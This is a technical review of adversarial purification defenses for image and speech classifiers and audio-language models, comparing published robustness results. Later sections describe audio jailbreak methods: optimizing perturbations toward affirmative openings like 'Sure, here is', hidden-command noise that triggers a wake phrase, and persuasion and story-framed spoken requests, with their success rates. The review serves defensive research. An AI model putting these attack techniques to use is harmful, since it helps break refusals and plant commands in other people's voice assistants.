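All the evidence here comes from images. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with gradients from the adjoint method, and later researchers repeated the test with better gradients. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255 (eight brightness levels).

| Study | Weaker gradients | Accuracy | Better gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
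| Lee and Kim | adjoint | 74.4 | shorter process | 46.8 |
| Du and colleagues | adjoint, original test | 70.6 | exact | 42.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues, one purification | earlier published result | 62.1 | exact | 48.1 |
| Kassis and colleagues, worst of ten | DiffHammer's code | 36.9 | exact | 17.2 |

*ADBM* (2024) also reports about 46% with exact gradients. DiffPure therefore still offers some protection, but much less than the original test suggested.

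Under Lee and Kim's attack, DiffPure kept 47% accuracy, while an adversarially trained classifier of the same design kept 66%. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure did better than adversarial training.

Weak gradients can also hide the effect of a design choice. Lee and Kim tested a purifier that uses the incoming image to guide each denoising step. When the attack used the identity approximation, accuracy under attack was 74–76% with or without guidance. When it used gradients through a shorter process, accuracy was 38% without guidance and 7% with the version that preserved the image best. That version also had the highest accuracy on clean images, 94% compared with 88% without guidance, but by keeping more of the image it also kept more of the perturbation.

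The lowest figure in the table, 17.2%, comes from counting an attack as successful if any one of ten purified copies fools the classifier. Under a majority vote over ten copies, accuracy was 39.5%. Du and colleagues object that counting the first success can overstate an attack. They purified images from an earlier attack, DiffAttack, 50 times each and measured 62% accuracy, compared with 47% in the DiffAttack paper. Their own attack, scored the same way, left 42.8%, close to Kassis and colleagues' majority-vote result. The two groups therefore largely agree about DiffPure when the system combines many purified copies. The worst-of-ten figure is still the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying.

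Voting does not stop every attack. Kassis and colleagues also built one that uses filters to make smooth changes across neighboring pixels, because the purifier's noise easily masks changes to individual pixels. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% under a majority vote over 128 copies. This result is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the attack limits how different the image looks instead of capping the change to each pixel. Kassis and colleagues expect speech purifiers to have the same weaknesses, but they didn't test any, and the filters would have to be redesigned for audio.

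Newer papers on purifiers have started to account for these findings. *NADD* acknowledges that the adjoint method can overstate robustness and uses a diffusion model with few enough steps that full gradients can be computed.

A test that uses exact gradients can still be unreliable. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes two further checks on purifiers for images of web pages. In the first, running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. In the second, the attacker could change each pixel by half its full range, enough to turn any page uniformly gray, yet the two purifiers tested kept 30% and 35% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from lucky guesses on a sample of only ten pages, but the attack may also have still been failing to find perturbations that work.

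### AudioPure's evaluation

Wu and colleagues attacked AudioPure with the adjoint method. The table gives percent accuracy on spoken digits. The two middle columns are for 100-iteration PGD attacks with the usual budgets of 0.002 (L∞) and 0.253 (L2). FAKEBOB is the query-based attack.

| Defense | Clean | L∞ | L2 | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Average smoothing | 100 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
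| Adversarial training | 100 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 84 | 84 | 86 |

The other simple filters did no better than smoothing. Adversarial training used L∞ attacks with the same budget, which may explain why it did worse against L2 attacks. AudioPure, which has no such training, did equally well against both types of attack. Adversarial training did better than AudioPure on clean speech and against FAKEBOB.

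Wu and colleagues also compared AudioPure with two other purifiers. For Defense-GAN, they trained a generator called WaveGAN on the digits. With this purifier, the classifier labeled only 8% of clean digits correctly, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing, and none under attack. This result is weak evidence about how well Defense-GAN resists attacks, because the generator couldn't reproduce the digits.

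A more informative comparison is with Conv-TasNet, a voice-separation network trained here to remove perturbations from attacked digits. With this denoiser, accuracy was 98% on clean speech but only 1% under 70 iterations of PGD. After further training on attacks computed through the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy was 90% on clean speech and 41% under attack. Similar training didn't help AudioPure, whose accuracy under attack was 82% instead of 84% when its diffusion model was fine-tuned on perturbed recordings.

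To test the effect of randomness, they averaged gradients over different numbers of draws and found that accuracy barely changed. This makes noisy gradients less likely to explain AudioPure's result. Averaging would not remove a systematic error in the adjoint method, so the test doesn't rule one out.

The test doesn't show how well AudioPure would resist repeated attempts either. Suppose the 84% comes from purifying each attacked clip once. If the same 16% of clips failed every time, 84% would still be classified correctly in all ten of ten attempts. If every clip had an independent 16% chance of failing at each attempt, only 17% would be. This difference matters much more for a voice login than for recognizing a spoken digit.

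### Were the adjoint gradients strong enough?

Wu and colleagues describe their gradients as accurate full gradients, but don't compare them with exact ones. Some results suggest that the attack worked reasonably well. Accuracy under attack stopped falling after about 70 iterations. With five diffusion steps, it fell to zero when the budget was large enough, as it should if the attack can exploit a larger budget.

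The results for FAKEBOB, which can only query the system, are less reassuring. An attacker with gradients should do much better. The L∞ gradient attack left accuracy 20 points lower than FAKEBOB did for the undefended classifier and 21 points lower for the adversarially trained one, but for AudioPure the difference was only two points. Perhaps nearly all the clips that can be attacked within this budget are easy for both methods, but poor gradients would also produce such a small difference.

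The adjoint method's gradients may also be inaccurate because the method relies on small steps, and AudioPure's are large. In the idealized example, its three reverse steps remove half, two thirds and then all of the remaining noise. The solver that Wu and colleagues describe evaluates the network at the start of each step. When it works backward from the purified waveform $x_0$ to reconstruct $x_1$, it therefore runs the network on $x_0$, which no longer contains the noise, whereas the purifier ran it on $x_1$, which still did. The network's two estimates can differ considerably, and so can their gradients.

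The size of the error is unknown. DiffPure's drop of about 28 points can't be applied directly to AudioPure, because DiffPure's purification has many more steps in which errors can build up. But AudioPure leads adversarial training by only 13 points under the L∞ attack, so an overestimate half as large as DiffPure's would erase that lead. The comparison may also favor AudioPure because adversarial training and the Conv-TasNet denoiser didn't require the adjoint method, so the attacks on them used ordinary gradients.

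The anonymous rerun of AudioPure doesn't state its attack budgets, so it can't settle the question. A better test, using exact gradients, would be simple to run. Lee and Kim computed exact gradients through 20 steps, and AudioPure uses three, on clips of only 16,000 samples. If memory ran out, recomputing the steps would solve the problem.

### Adaptive attacks on speaker verification

Bai and colleagues repeated their 50-iteration MI-FGSM attack on their speaker verification system, this time computing gradients through each purifier. The table gives equal error rates in percent, first for the attack computed without the purifier and then for the attack computed through it. Without a purifier, the rate under attack was 69.35%.

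| Purifier | Purifier ignored | Purifier included |
|---|---|---|
| Plain noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| AudioPure, one step | 3.85 | 10.40 |
| Learned noise, one step | 4.45 | 11.15 |
| Learned noise, two steps | 4.10 | 9.35 |
| Learned noise, then its own denoiser | 5.45 | 20.60 |
| Learned noise added directly (PnP-Gaussian) | 6.70 | 53.30 |

Once the attack included the purifier, the error rate was four times as high with plain noise as with AudioPure.

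One explanation is that denoising really helps. To beat plain noise, the attacker needs a perturbation that still works when the noise is added. A diffusion model might remove even that perturbation because it doesn't look like speech. The earlier tests could have missed this benefit because noise alone had already reduced the error rate almost to its level on genuine speech.

The other explanation is that the denoising network makes the attacker's gradients less useful. When the defense only adds noise, the attacker's gradient is the verifier's gradient at a noisy recording. With AudioPure, the gradient also passes through a large network, which may make it more erratic. If so, a perturbation that beats AudioPure might exist even though this attack failed to find it.

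The other rows are some evidence against the idea that denoising gives the protection. Learned noise without a denoiser did almost as well as AudioPure, and adding that method's own denoiser nearly doubled the error rate. But a network in the gradient's path doesn't reliably stop an attack either. PnP-Gaussian also uses a network to choose its noise, and it did worse than plain noise, perhaps because the network gave the attacker something extra to manipulate. The learned-noise methods were also trained on attacked recordings, so some of their protection could be genuine.

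A simple experiment could distinguish the two explanations by computing perturbations through plain noise and then testing them on AudioPure. The attack would use the identity function in place of the denoiser. That approximation was poor for DiffPure, but it should be much better for one-step AudioPure, whose output had almost the same measured quality as speech with plain noise. A rise in the error rate toward 40% would mean that poor gradients had been protecting AudioPure, while a rate that stayed near 10% would mean that the denoiser does remove these perturbations. Bai and colleagues don't report such a test.

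They also don't describe averaging over random draws. The attack carries part of each gradient into the next iteration, which has a similar effect if the noise changes every time, but 50 iterations with one draw each is a modest effort. A stronger attack could raise any of the error rates in the last column. An informed attacker can therefore raise one-step AudioPure's error rate to at least 10.40%, more than three times its rate on genuine speech.

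### Certified robustness

A certificate avoids the question of whether an attack was strong enough, because it holds for every perturbation up to a given size. Wu and colleagues obtained certificates with randomized smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019. If the winning digit's share of the votes is at least $p$, no perturbation with an L2 size below

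$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The system sees only a sample of all possible noise, so $p$ is a cautious estimate and the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. For $\sigma=0.5$, a radius of 0.25 requires about 69% of the votes.

Certifying a large radius takes far more noise than AudioPure normally uses. At its default noise level of 0.0245, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only about 0.09 at the usual 99.9% confidence. Wu and colleagues used noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0, which are at least 20 times the default and probably louder than the speech.

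They removed it with one-shot denoising. *DiffSmooth* (2023) shows that the result approximates the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one. When the noise hides which digit someone said, this average can be a blend of several digits. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of digits for which the vote is correct and certified to the given L2 radius.

| Method | Noise level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
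|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Classifier trained on noisy speech | 0.5 | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
| One-shot denoising | 0.5 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |
| One-shot denoising | 1.0 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

One-shot denoising certifies 40% of the digits at a radius of 0.25, and AudioPure kept 84% accuracy under L2 attacks of almost the same size (0.253). These figures describe different systems, so AudioPure's true accuracy need not lie between them. AudioPure adds a little noise, denoises in three steps and classifies once, while one-shot denoising adds a lot of noise, denoises in one step and takes a vote.

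Most of the gap comes from the noise rather than the attack. Only 45% of the digits are certified even at a radius of zero, and guaranteeing robustness to perturbations lowers that by just five points. The diffusion model also adds little at this radius, since a classifier trained on noisy speech reaches 39%. The diffusion model's lead grows at larger radii, and it works without retraining the classifier.

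The paper's definition of the noise level is ambiguous. In randomized smoothing, $\sigma$ normally means the standard deviation, but the appendix writes the noisy recording as $x + \sqrt{\sigma}\,z$, which makes $\sigma$ the variance. A level of 0.5 would then mean a standard deviation of 0.71, equivalent to about 89 steps of DiffWave's noise schedule instead of 66. If the program added that much noise but used 0.5 in the formula for the radius, the stated radii are too small, and the radius of 0.25 should be about 0.35. If it added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the stated radii are correct. They would be too large only if the program calculated them using more noise than it added. At a level of 1.0 the two definitions agree.

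The diffusion model and the classifier have to process all 100,000 noisy copies of each recording. This would take more than an hour for a one-second clip at the speed Bai and colleagues measured for one-step AudioPure on an expensive graphics card. Processing many copies at once could shorten that time.

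## Purifiers in front of audio-language models

In an audio-language model, an audio encoder, often the one from the speech recognizer Whisper, turns the recording into a series of vectors. A language model then generates an answer from these vectors and any accompanying text. A purifier can clean the audio before it reaches the encoder, just as it would for a speech recognizer. But someone attacking an audio-language model usually wants an answer that the model should refuse to give.

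### Refusals, long recordings and sounds other than speech

Because a model that has begun to agree tends to go on complying, the attacker only has to pick opening words $t_1, \dots, t_n$, such as "Sure, here is", and look for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid x+\delta,\; t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each word. The purifier has to make a refusal likely again.

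Open-ended answers make it hard to tell whether the purifier has succeeded. Researchers search the answer for telltale phrases or ask another language model to judge it, and a broken answer can count as safe. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) tested harmful requests told as spoken stories. When these attacks failed on Qwen2.5-Omni, only 13% of the failures were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped early, repeated itself, or both. A purifier that garbled the speech could therefore look like a good defense, so a test also has to measure how well the model handles ordinary requests.

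Ordinary requests to an audio-language model can be about more than words, such as which instrument is playing, whether a caller sounds upset, or what the background noise is. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that encoders with continuous outputs preserve tone and similar cues, but also give attackers more to exploit. A diffusion model trained only on clean speech has no examples of violins or barking dogs to learn from, so it may remove either as noise, and the word error rate would not show the loss.

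Recordings can also be much longer. When Fan and colleagues purified speech with DiffWave, they cut it into one-second pieces and purified each separately. One kind of spoken jailbreak in *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lasts five and a half minutes on average, or about 330 pieces. Some cuts would fall in the middle of a word, and the purifier could not use the sound on the other side of the cut. Transcription errors increased when WavePurifier used smaller windows, so this loss of context may matter.

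### Denoising the audio or repairing the model's activations

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) measured the safety and usefulness of simple audio defenses. They had synthetic voices read 246 harmful questions to two models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. Neither model gave a harmful answer to clean speech or to speech with random noise. PGD perturbations raised the attack success rate to 79% on Qwen2-Audio and 92% on LLaMA-Omni.

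The table compares defenses on Qwen2-Audio by attack success rate, word error rate on an easier and a harder set of LibriSpeech recordings, and a language model's rating out of 10 for answers to AIR-Bench, a set of questions about varied audio, including music. The denoiser is apparently a spectral gate, a filter that estimates the background level in each frequency band and turns down whatever falls below it. It is not a generative purifier. The rows labeled "repair" are for a method that works inside the model.

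| Defense | Attack success rate, % | Answer rating | Word error rate, easier speech, % | Word error rate, harder speech, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 6.77 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Denoiser | 0.8 | 6.28 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| White noise, level 0.02 | 2.4 | 5.96 | 7.3 | 21.3 |
| White noise, level 0.10 | 4.1 | 5.25 | 27.9 | 58.1 |
| Repair in the audio encoder, 10% of neurons | 0.1 | 6.41 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
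| Repair in the language model, 5% of neurons | 3.7 | 6.80 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Repair in the language model, 20% of neurons | 1.0 | 6.83 | 3.7 | 6.7 |

The denoiser stopped nearly every attack but lowered the answer rating by about half a point. Djanibekov and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive smoothing, which removes acoustic cues that the model needs. This explanation is plausible, since the transcripts got only slightly worse, but the researchers give no separate rating for music or background sound that would confirm it.

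This loss of quality led them to activation patching, the repair method in the table. They first compare each neuron's activation $A$ on clean and attacked recordings, and select the neurons that change most. In use, the model processes both the incoming recording and a denoised copy, and the selected neurons take their values from the copy:

$$A_i(x+\delta) \leftarrow A_i\big(\text{Denoise}(x+\delta)\big)$$

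The other neurons still receive the original sound with all its detail, which limits the damage the purifier can do. The method still needs a purifier, and it takes about three times as much computation as running the model once.

Patching in the language model has an advantage in usefulness but not in safety. With 20% of neurons patched, slightly more attacks succeeded than with the denoiser alone, and transcription was no better, but the answer rating stayed at the undefended level. The safety figures may be too favorable, because Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from the original clean recordings, which a real system would not have. In the patching tests, they used the denoiser only when measuring usefulness, so they never measured the safety of the complete defense.

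The scoring also favors the defenses. The program counts an attack as successful only if it finds a phrase such as "Sure" and no phrase of refusal, so nonsense counts as a successful defense. One variant, which adds a constant to some activations in the audio encoder, stopped every attack but had a word error rate of 86%. The denoiser's transcripts were good, so nonsense probably doesn't explain its result.

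A more serious problem is that the attacker ignored the defenses. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that testing weaker attackers is unnecessary because theirs could compute gradients through the model, but such an attacker could usually compute them through the denoiser as well.

### Noise, smoothing and downsampling on four models

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests three simple audio defenses against more kinds of attack. One adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, one averages neighboring samples, and one resamples the audio from 16 to 14 kHz and back. The models tested were Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni.

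Three of the six attacks add computed noise to the audio. AdvWave adds almost three seconds of it after the request, a variant spreads a perturbation with an L∞ budget of 0.03 over the request itself, and a third attack puts the same noise before every request. The other three attacks change the wording. One rewrites the request after each refusal, another puts examples of answered harmful requests before it, and the third uses persuasion techniques. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the four models and the three attacks of each kind.

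| Defense | Computed sound | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 33 |
| Gaussian noise | 18 | 33 |
| Smoothing | 25 | 32 |
| Downsampling | 25 | 32 |
| ALMGuard | 5 | 24 |

The audio defenses stopped half or more of the computed attacks and had almost no effect on attacks by wording.

Jin and colleagues propose ALMGuard, which adds the same precomputed pattern to the mel spectrogram of every recording to push the model toward refusing. Most versions change only 48 of the 128 mel bands, chosen because they affect refusals more than transcription. ALMGuard is close to the opposite of a purifier because it adds an adversarial perturbation as a defense, which may explain why it also has some effect on wording.

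Protection varied a lot between models. Gaussian noise cut AdvWave's success rate from 86% to 4% on Qwen2-Audio, but only from 78% to 55% on LLaMA-Omni. Both models use Whisper's encoder, so a good result on one model doesn't guarantee protection for others with the same encoder.

The harm to performance also varied by model. On Qwen2-Audio, noise raised the word error rate from 6.9% to 12.1% and lowered the answer rating from 6.25 to 5.65. On the newer Qwen2.5-Omni, the rating stayed at about 7.3. These ratings come only from the speech questions in AIR-Bench, so they don't measure harm to music or other sounds.

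Jin and colleagues then recomputed AdvWave on LLaMA-Omni with each defense included, to test an attacker who knows about the defense. The attack success rate was above 70% for all three audio defenses, and including smoothing strengthened the attack. They suggest that smoothing acts like extra variety in training and makes the computed noise more robust. ALMGuard did best, but the success rate against it was only 11.9% below that of the original attack.

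### EnCodec against a hidden command

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a generative purifier. Its attack makes the model detect a command that nobody spoke, and doesn't involve refusals. They computed four seconds of noise, with samples of up to 0.1, that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen", a phrase that could wake a voice assistant. The noise worked every time, both directly and after being played through a laptop speaker and recorded with a phone, even when the model was instructed to ignore background noise.

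They then passed both versions through EnCodec at different bitrates. The table gives the attack success rate over ten runs, in percent.

| EnCodec bitrate, kbps | No codec | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone recording | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EnCodec stopped the attack completely at 12 kbps or less, but the original attack file still worked half the time at 24 kbps, where the codec keeps more detail. This fits the pattern in speech recognition, where more codebooks let more of the perturbation through.

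Spectral gating did worse than EnCodec. At full strength it stopped the phone recording of the attack, but the original audio file still worked in 70% of runs. At 75% strength or less it stopped neither. Djanibekov and colleagues apparently used the same program and stopped 99% of attacks, but their attacker hadn't designed the perturbations to survive disturbances. Sadasivan and colleagues designed their perturbation to survive time shifts, added noise and missing frequency bands so that it would work through a loudspeaker, which probably also helped it survive the filter.

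The EnCodec result is narrow. The test used one target phrase and did not measure how well Qwen2-Audio handled ordinary requests after compression. The attack also did not account for EnCodec, and Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an informed attacker could adapt. Time shifts had defeated their own noise until they included shifts in the optimization. In May 2026, Roh and colleagues confirmed that perturbations made to survive compression still reach the model.

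### Inferences from speech recognition and speaker verification

Nobody appears to have published a test of a full diffusion or vocoder purifier in front of an audio-language model. Kayhan and Yan wrote in October 2026 that diffusion purification of audio had mainly been studied for speech recognition. The survey in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* lists only one purification method, adding Gaussian noise. What follows is therefore inferred from other speech systems.

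**AudioPure, inferred from speaker verification.** One-step AudioPure would probably do about as well as Jin and colleagues' plain noise against attackers who ignore the purifier, protecting Qwen2-Audio well and LLaMA-Omni poorly. It might do better than plain noise against attackers who know about the purifier, though the reason for its lead in speaker verification is unclear. It would probably not stop Sadasivan and colleagues' original adversarial noise, which they computed to survive random noise of up to 0.02 per sample (a standard deviation of about 0.012, or 0.02/√3).

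Results from speech recognition suggest how well a vocoder would protect an audio-language model. Whisper's encoder takes a mel spectrogram as input, so most of the perturbation would survive a faithful vocoder and reach the encoder. In speech recognition, an informed attacker could garble transcripts through a vocoder but failed to force a chosen sentence. Breaking a refusal is probably between these two in difficulty, because the attacker needs particular opening words, but only a few, and many different openings would work.

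*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) reports that Whisper's word error rate on attacked speech was 38% without a defense and 9–11% with each of three neural codecs. Qwen2-Audio uses the encoder of a larger Whisper model, so a neural codec would probably weaken perturbations there too, at least when the attacker doesn't account for it. But even if the speech can be transcribed correctly again, the model may not go back to refusing a harmful request. The language model receives the encoder's vectors rather than a transcript, and a perturbation could change those vectors enough to affect the answer without changing any recognized word.

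**Noise before or after the request.** An attack like AdvWave would give a purifier trained on speech several seconds of audio that contain no speech. A diffusion model might flatten this noise or turn it into something like speech. Either change would probably break an attack computed without the purifier, but this guess has less evidence behind it than the others because earlier studies mostly tested perturbations spread over the speech itself.

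### Wording, speaking style and repeated attempts

Many jailbreaks contain no computed perturbation. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* tested several kinds of jailbreak on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests converted to speech. The table gives the average attack success rates without a defense. The study didn't test any purifiers, so the last column is an inference from how they treat speech.

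| What the attacker changes | Attempts | Attack success rate, % | Likely effect of a purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 7.1 | Reproduces the request |
| Adds harmless material around the request | 1 | 16.5 | Reproduces it |
| Uses an explicit jailbreak prompt | 1 | 17.6 | Reproduces it |
| Wraps the request in a story or role-play | 1 | 37.6 | Reproduces it |
| Alters the signal: speed, pitch, noise, echo, compression, pauses | up to 20 | 22.3 | May reduce noise and echo, but keeps speed, pitch and pauses |
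| Varies the speaker: language, accent, emotion, age, gender, speaking rate | up to 20 | 45.8 | Mostly reproduces it |

The last two rows count an attack as successful if any of 20 versions works, so they reflect both the changes and the repeated attempts. If each direct request had an independent 7.1% chance of success, repetition alone would raise the success rate to 77% over 20 attempts. Altering the signal 20 times succeeded only 22% of the time, so most requests that a model refuses once are evidently hard to get through with small variations. Varying the speaker worked twice as often with the same number of attempts, which suggests that language and speaking style also have an effect.

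For requests told as stories, the wording matters far more than the delivery. *Now You Hear Me* presented the same stories as text, as neutral speech and as speech in a deliberate style. The attack success rates were 44%, 49% and 58% on GPT-4o Realtime, 86%, 88% and 89% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 99%, 80% and 85% on Qwen2.5-Omni. The deliberate style added one to nine points over neutral speech. A purifier that flattened every voice to a neutral tone could remove only those points, and the model could no longer detect a speaker's emotion from their tone.

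Peng and colleagues found that persuasion works almost as well in speech as in writing. Averaged over 12 models, it succeeded for 93% of spoken requests and 95% of written ones, counting a request as a success if any of 40 attempts worked. Their strongest attack, at 97%, was a different version of AdvWave from the one Jin and colleagues tested. Peng's version uses a language model to rewrite the request over 30 rounds and then converts the result to speech. A purifier may remove the computed noise in Jin's version, but it would still reproduce the rewritten words in Peng's.

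Purification could help an attacker who relies on wording. In tests by Jin and colleagues, persuasion succeeded on Qwen2.5-Omni 78% of the time without a defense and 84–86% with noise, smoothing or downsampling. On Lyra-Base, noise raised the success rate of the example-based attack from 43% to 55%. A purifier that draws new noise for every recording also gives the attacker a slightly different version each time, much like the deliberate signal changes in the table. A fair test of a purifier should therefore include unperturbed harmful requests, repeated many times.

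Computed perturbations matter most when the attacker is not the user. Someone who wants forbidden information can try a story, which took about 12 seconds per request in the study of ten models, versus 75 seconds for 20 versions of the speaker. But someone who wants another person's assistant to send money can't read the command aloud without being noticed. Sadasivan and colleagues give this reason for studying hidden commands, which could affect many bystanders at once. A purifier is better suited to this threat, because removing the perturbation also removes the command.

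### Comparison with defenses inside the model

Attacks that rely on wording require a defense that responds to what the request means. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) looked for where the model's own safety training fails. For each layer of six models, they trained a simple classifier to separate harmful requests that had succeeded from harmless ones. The middle and later layers contained enough information to tell the two apart, yet the probability of beginning a refusal stayed near zero. The models evidently encoded the risk, but this did not trigger a refusal, and cleaner audio would not change that.

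AEGIS uses this information through a small network that reads one middle layer and estimates the risk. If the estimate is high, the network switches on small trained additions to later layers, which push the model toward refusing.

Liao and colleagues tested transcription but no purifier. Whisper converts the recording to text, and the model receives only that text. This is like an extreme purifier that keeps the words and discards everything else. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from Qwen2-Audio on three sets of jailbreaks, and the percentage-point change in how often it refused harmless requests. For this comparison, they trained AEGIS without examples from the set it was tested on.

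| Defense | Spoken jailbreak prompts | Spelled-out words, varied voices and languages | Conversations between several speakers | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| Transcription | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 |
| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

Transcription made almost no difference to spoken jailbreak prompts, as expected if the harm is in the words. It nearly doubled the rate of unsafe answers in the second set, possibly because the model understands spelled-out words and foreign languages more easily as text. Peng and colleagues also found that jailbreaks written for text models worked better in writing than in speech, 50% compared with 38% on average. Transcription did stop most of the attacks in conversations, which seem to depend on something missing from a transcript, perhaps the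 change of speakers, that an ordinary purifier is meant to preserve.

ALMGuard gave no protection on any of the three sets, even though Liao and colleagues retrained it on the same data as AEGIS. These sets consist mainly of jailbreaks that work through wording, voices or the arrangement of speakers, whereas ALMGuard did well against computed sounds in its own tests.

AEGIS was much better on all three sets, but it needs access to the model's internal layers, whereas a purifier can protect a model that its user cannot modify. Liao and colleagues did not test AEGIS against attackers who know about it. Such an attacker could try to keep the risk estimate low while making the model produce a harmful answer.
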